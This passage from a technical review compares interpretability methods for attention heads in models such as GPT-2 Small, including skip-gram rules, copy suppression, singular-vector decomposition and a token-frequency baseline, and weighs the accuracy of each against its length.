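|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
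| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 43% |

With a threshold of 30%, the feature would become active at the second occurrence. A skip-gram rule can't express this because it depends only on whether a word is present. Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples of counting, so it is unclear how common counting is.

### How well the rules predict

Friedman and colleagues tested skip-gram rules on 100 randomly chosen features from each head. For each feature, they ranked 10,000 pairs of input features in one of two ways. The first used only the weights and multiplied the two scores. The second used training examples to estimate how much each pair affected the feature. They then predicted that the feature would be active wherever at least one of the top pairs appeared.

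The evaluation used separate examples, half with the feature active and half without. The main text describes 100 examples of each kind, split in two, while the appendix describes 150 of each, split in three. Either way, 50 of each were left for the final evaluation. The researchers measured precision, the share of predicted activations that were real, and recall, the share of real activations that the rules predicted. Adding rules generally improved the approximation, and Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 rules describe most features well. Ranking pairs by their effect on training examples gave higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. In later layers, the rules fitted less well and more were needed, perhaps partly because the input features there no longer correspond to single tokens.

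The test is easier than applying the rules to ordinary text. It used the examples where the feature was most active and a random set where it was inactive, so few of the inactive examples were near misses. A text with "://" and "com" but also "twitter" would rarely appear among them, though the skip-gram rule fails on such texts. The measured precision is therefore probably too high. The test also ignores how active a feature is, and the evaluation texts came from the autoencoders' training data.

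Absence rules seem too common to leave out. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues took the strongest skip-gram pair and looked for a distractor, a source feature that attracts more attention and has a negative value score. They report distractors for most features, and more often in later layers. For the first layer, the paper gives the share as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. The distractor was present in 5% to 25% of the texts containing the skip-gram, and the output feature was less active when the distractor was present.

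They also added one to four copies of the distractor word to the start of texts, and the feature became less active with each copy. This supports a causal effect, but any extra word takes some attention away from the others. The result would be more convincing if adding the same number of unrelated words caused a smaller drop.

### Absence rules and copy suppression

An absence rule and copy suppression can both make a word less likely, but through different mechanisms:

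| | Absence rule | Copy suppression |
|---|---|---|
| The head attends to | A distractor in the text | An earlier copy of the word that the model is predicting |
| What decreases | A different output that the head would otherwise have written | The logit of the attended word |
| Main cause | Attention moves away from the useful source | The head writes against the word's unembedding direction |
| Expected effect of ablating the head's direct path | The missing output doesn't return | The suppressed word becomes more likely |

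The last row gives a practical test. Like L31H13 in Gemma 3, the head in the web address example only stops supplying a signal, so removing it can't bring that signal back. The distinction would be less clear for a distractor with a strongly negative value score, because the head would then both stop supplying a signal and write in the opposite direction.

The conditions differ too. In the first layer, whether an absence rule applies depends on the tokens in the text, not on the model's current predictions.

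### Splitting a head along its singular vectors

Unlike autoencoders, which have to learn their features from text, singular value decomposition finds directions from the weights alone. Franco and Crovella used it to explain individual attention scores. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied it to the QK and OV circuits of every head in GPT-2 Small, and to the MLPs, to find which directions a task needs.

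They gave each direction a multiplier $m_k$ between 0 and 1. They then adjusted all the multipliers to minimise

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

where $\pi$ is the original model's prediction and $\pi_m$ is the prediction with the multipliers in place. The first term penalises changes to the predictions, and the second penalises every direction that stays in use. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and length. For the OV circuits and MLPs, what the multipliers removed was not simply deleted but replaced with activity from an altered prompt.

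They did this separately for three tasks: IOI, choosing between "he" and "she", and completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one. They trained, adjusted and tested on separate prompts, with 1,000 test prompts for IOI:

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% | 79% | 70% |
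| "He" or "she" | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% | 77% | 75% |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% | not given | not given |

Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which both models make the same top prediction. The 33% exact match for years is low, but it may exaggerate the problem because many different years are correct. The IOI result shows that a small share of directions accounts for most of the performance on the task, but the other directions could still matter for other text.

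For L9H6, one of the name movers, Ahmad and colleagues describe three QK directions with different roles:

| Direction | Pattern in its attention scores | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first token scores 20 to 25 times higher than later ones | Finding the start of the text |
| 7 | Names average +3.52 and verbs such as "went" average −4.44 | Separating people from actions |
| 28 | In one sentence, "Kevin" scores 5.22 at first mention and 2.07 at the second | Marking important names |

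The other two name movers have similar patterns. Along one direction in L9H9, for example, a repeated name scores 2.31 points lower than its first mention.

This is good evidence that the directions respond to different things, but weaker evidence that L9H6 has three functions. All 64 terms add up to a single attention score. The head has to prefer names to verbs and avoid the repeated name in order to move the right name, so directions 7 and 28 could be two parts of one function. Showing that the functions are separate would require more evidence, such as an experiment in which removing one direction eliminates one behavior but leaves another intact. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully established what each direction causes.

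Their most direct causal test used OV directions from several heads that promote words like "he" or "she". They replaced each direction's activity with its average from prompts about the opposite gender. At normal strength, this changed 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". Multiplying the effect by five changed every prediction of both kinds, but it also pushed the logit difference far beyond its usual range, from 2 to 3 in favour of the right pronoun to around 10 or more against it. The directions therefore affect the pronoun, but at normal strength they usually reverse it only from "he" to "she".

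The same experiment shows why the weights alone can mislead. The largest OV direction in L11H7 strongly promotes "her" and "herself", but it was almost equally active in prompts about men and women (averages of 0.755 and 0.774). It therefore could not help the model choose, and its learned multiplier was close to zero.

### How much follows from the tokens alone

Before giving a head a complicated description, one should check how far a simple one goes. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, propose a baseline that uses only which tokens are present. For each head, let $W_{st}$ be the average attention from token $s$ to token $t$ in texts where both occur, and let $\mu_t$ be the average vector that the head moves from $t$. If no token repeats, the prediction for a text $X$ that ends in $s$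 is

$$\hat{h} = \sum_{t \in X} \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}\; \mu_t$$

Suppose "and" gives an average of 0.3 of its attention to "love", 0.1 to "fair" and 0.1 to "in". In a text that contains only these three sources, the baseline predicts attention of 60%, 20% and 20%. This prediction doesn't depend on the order of the words or on what the model is about to predict.

To rank GPT-2 Small's heads, Adler and colleagues averaged each head's real and predicted outputs for every token and compared their directions. The score is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated:

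| Function | Heads | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to copies of the current token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | 0.001, 0.033, 0.077 |
| Attends to the previous token | L1H0, L2H3, L2H5 | 0.088, 0.093, 0.098 |
| Induction | L7H10, L6H9, L5H5 | 0.250, 0.257, 0.288 |
| Name mover | L10H0, L9H6, L9H9 | 0.248, 0.260, 0.262 |
| Carries information about position | L1H3, L1H2, L1H8 | 0.392, 0.411, 0.412 |

Duplicate-token heads score low because their attention depends on whether two tokens are the same, which $W_{st}$ captures directly. L1H5, which links words from the same category, also scores only 0.082, as expected if its attention depends mainly on the tokens.

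The low scores for previous-token heads need more careful interpretation. In any single text, the baseline predicts these heads' attention badly because it spreads attention over all the tokens, while the head puts nearly all of its attention on one. These errors cancel when Adler and colleagues average over many texts. The short rule "attends to the previous token" would predict an individual case much better than the baseline.

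Induction heads and name movers score higher for different reasons. An induction head's attention depends on earlier text, so the baseline mainly gets the attention wrong. With name movers, more of the error comes from the content they move, which has picked up information from its context. But a high score doesn't identify either function, because the three highest-scoring heads carry information about position. L10H7 is in neither the top 20 nor the bottom 15, although its attention depends on the model's predictions, possibly because the baseline tracks only the 1,000 most common tokens, which leaves out many of the names and nouns that L10H7 suppresses.

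The ranking was almost identical on two separate halves of the text, with a correlation of 0.999. But Adler and colleagues estimated the averages and measured the heads on the same text, so the head scores aren't held-out results. They did use separate documents to test how well the baseline predicts each token's average state through the layers.

The baseline also leaves out much of what attention does for the model. When Adler and colleagues replaced every head in GPT-2 Small with its baseline, the loss rose by 2.36 on 60 samples of ordinary text and by 9.19 on prompts that required induction.

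### Length and accuracy

These methods predict different things, so their scores don't share a scale. Their length and the way their developers tested them can still be compared:

| Description | What it predicts | Number of parts | Tested on held-out inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression | Which logits L10H7 lowers, given its real attention | One rule | Scored on ordinary web text and followed into new tasks |
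| Autoencoder features | A layer's output | 3 to 21 active at a time in GPT-2 Small | Not for the roles of heads, which came from reading examples |
| Extracted rules | Whether an output feature is active | About 100 per feature | Yes, for skip-gram rules |
| Singular directions | The model's predictions on one task | 3% to 9% of all directions | Yes for the predictions, but not for the proposed roles |
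| Token baseline | A head's average output for each token | About a million average attention weights per head | Not for the ranking of heads |

A full list of rules can become very long. Friedman and colleagues' autoencoders have 2,048 features per head, so 100 rules per feature would make about 200,000 rules, about as many as the numbers in the query, key, value and output matrices of a GPT-2 Small head (197,000). The list could still be useful, because someone interested in one feature needs only its 100 rules, but it wouldn't be a shorter description of the head than the matrices are. MAPS has a similar limit, since every new relation adds another list of word pairs.

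Length also depends on what a rule can express. Copy suppression fits in one sentence because it refers to "the word the model is predicting", whatever that word is. A list of skip-grams would need a separate entry for every word that L10H7 can suppress. The token baseline has a million entries per head but still can't express the rule, because its output doesn't depend on which word the model is predicting.

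But a short statement can rely on many fitted constants that don't appear in its wording. The best rule for predicting L10H7's attention needed about 100,000 of them. A fair comparison would count those constants and show how accuracy on held-out text changes as the description grows. Friedman and colleagues come closest to this by plotting precision and recall against the number of rules.

The same approach could settle whether a head has a second function. If it does, adding a second rule should improve predictions on held-out text more than adding a random rule of the same length. Luger and colleagues suggest a more direct test: split the head into several simpler heads, each with one behavior, and check whether together they reproduce the original. For the head in Claude Haiku 3.5, this would mean one part for long words, one for newlines and one for years, which would have to stop at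 1986.
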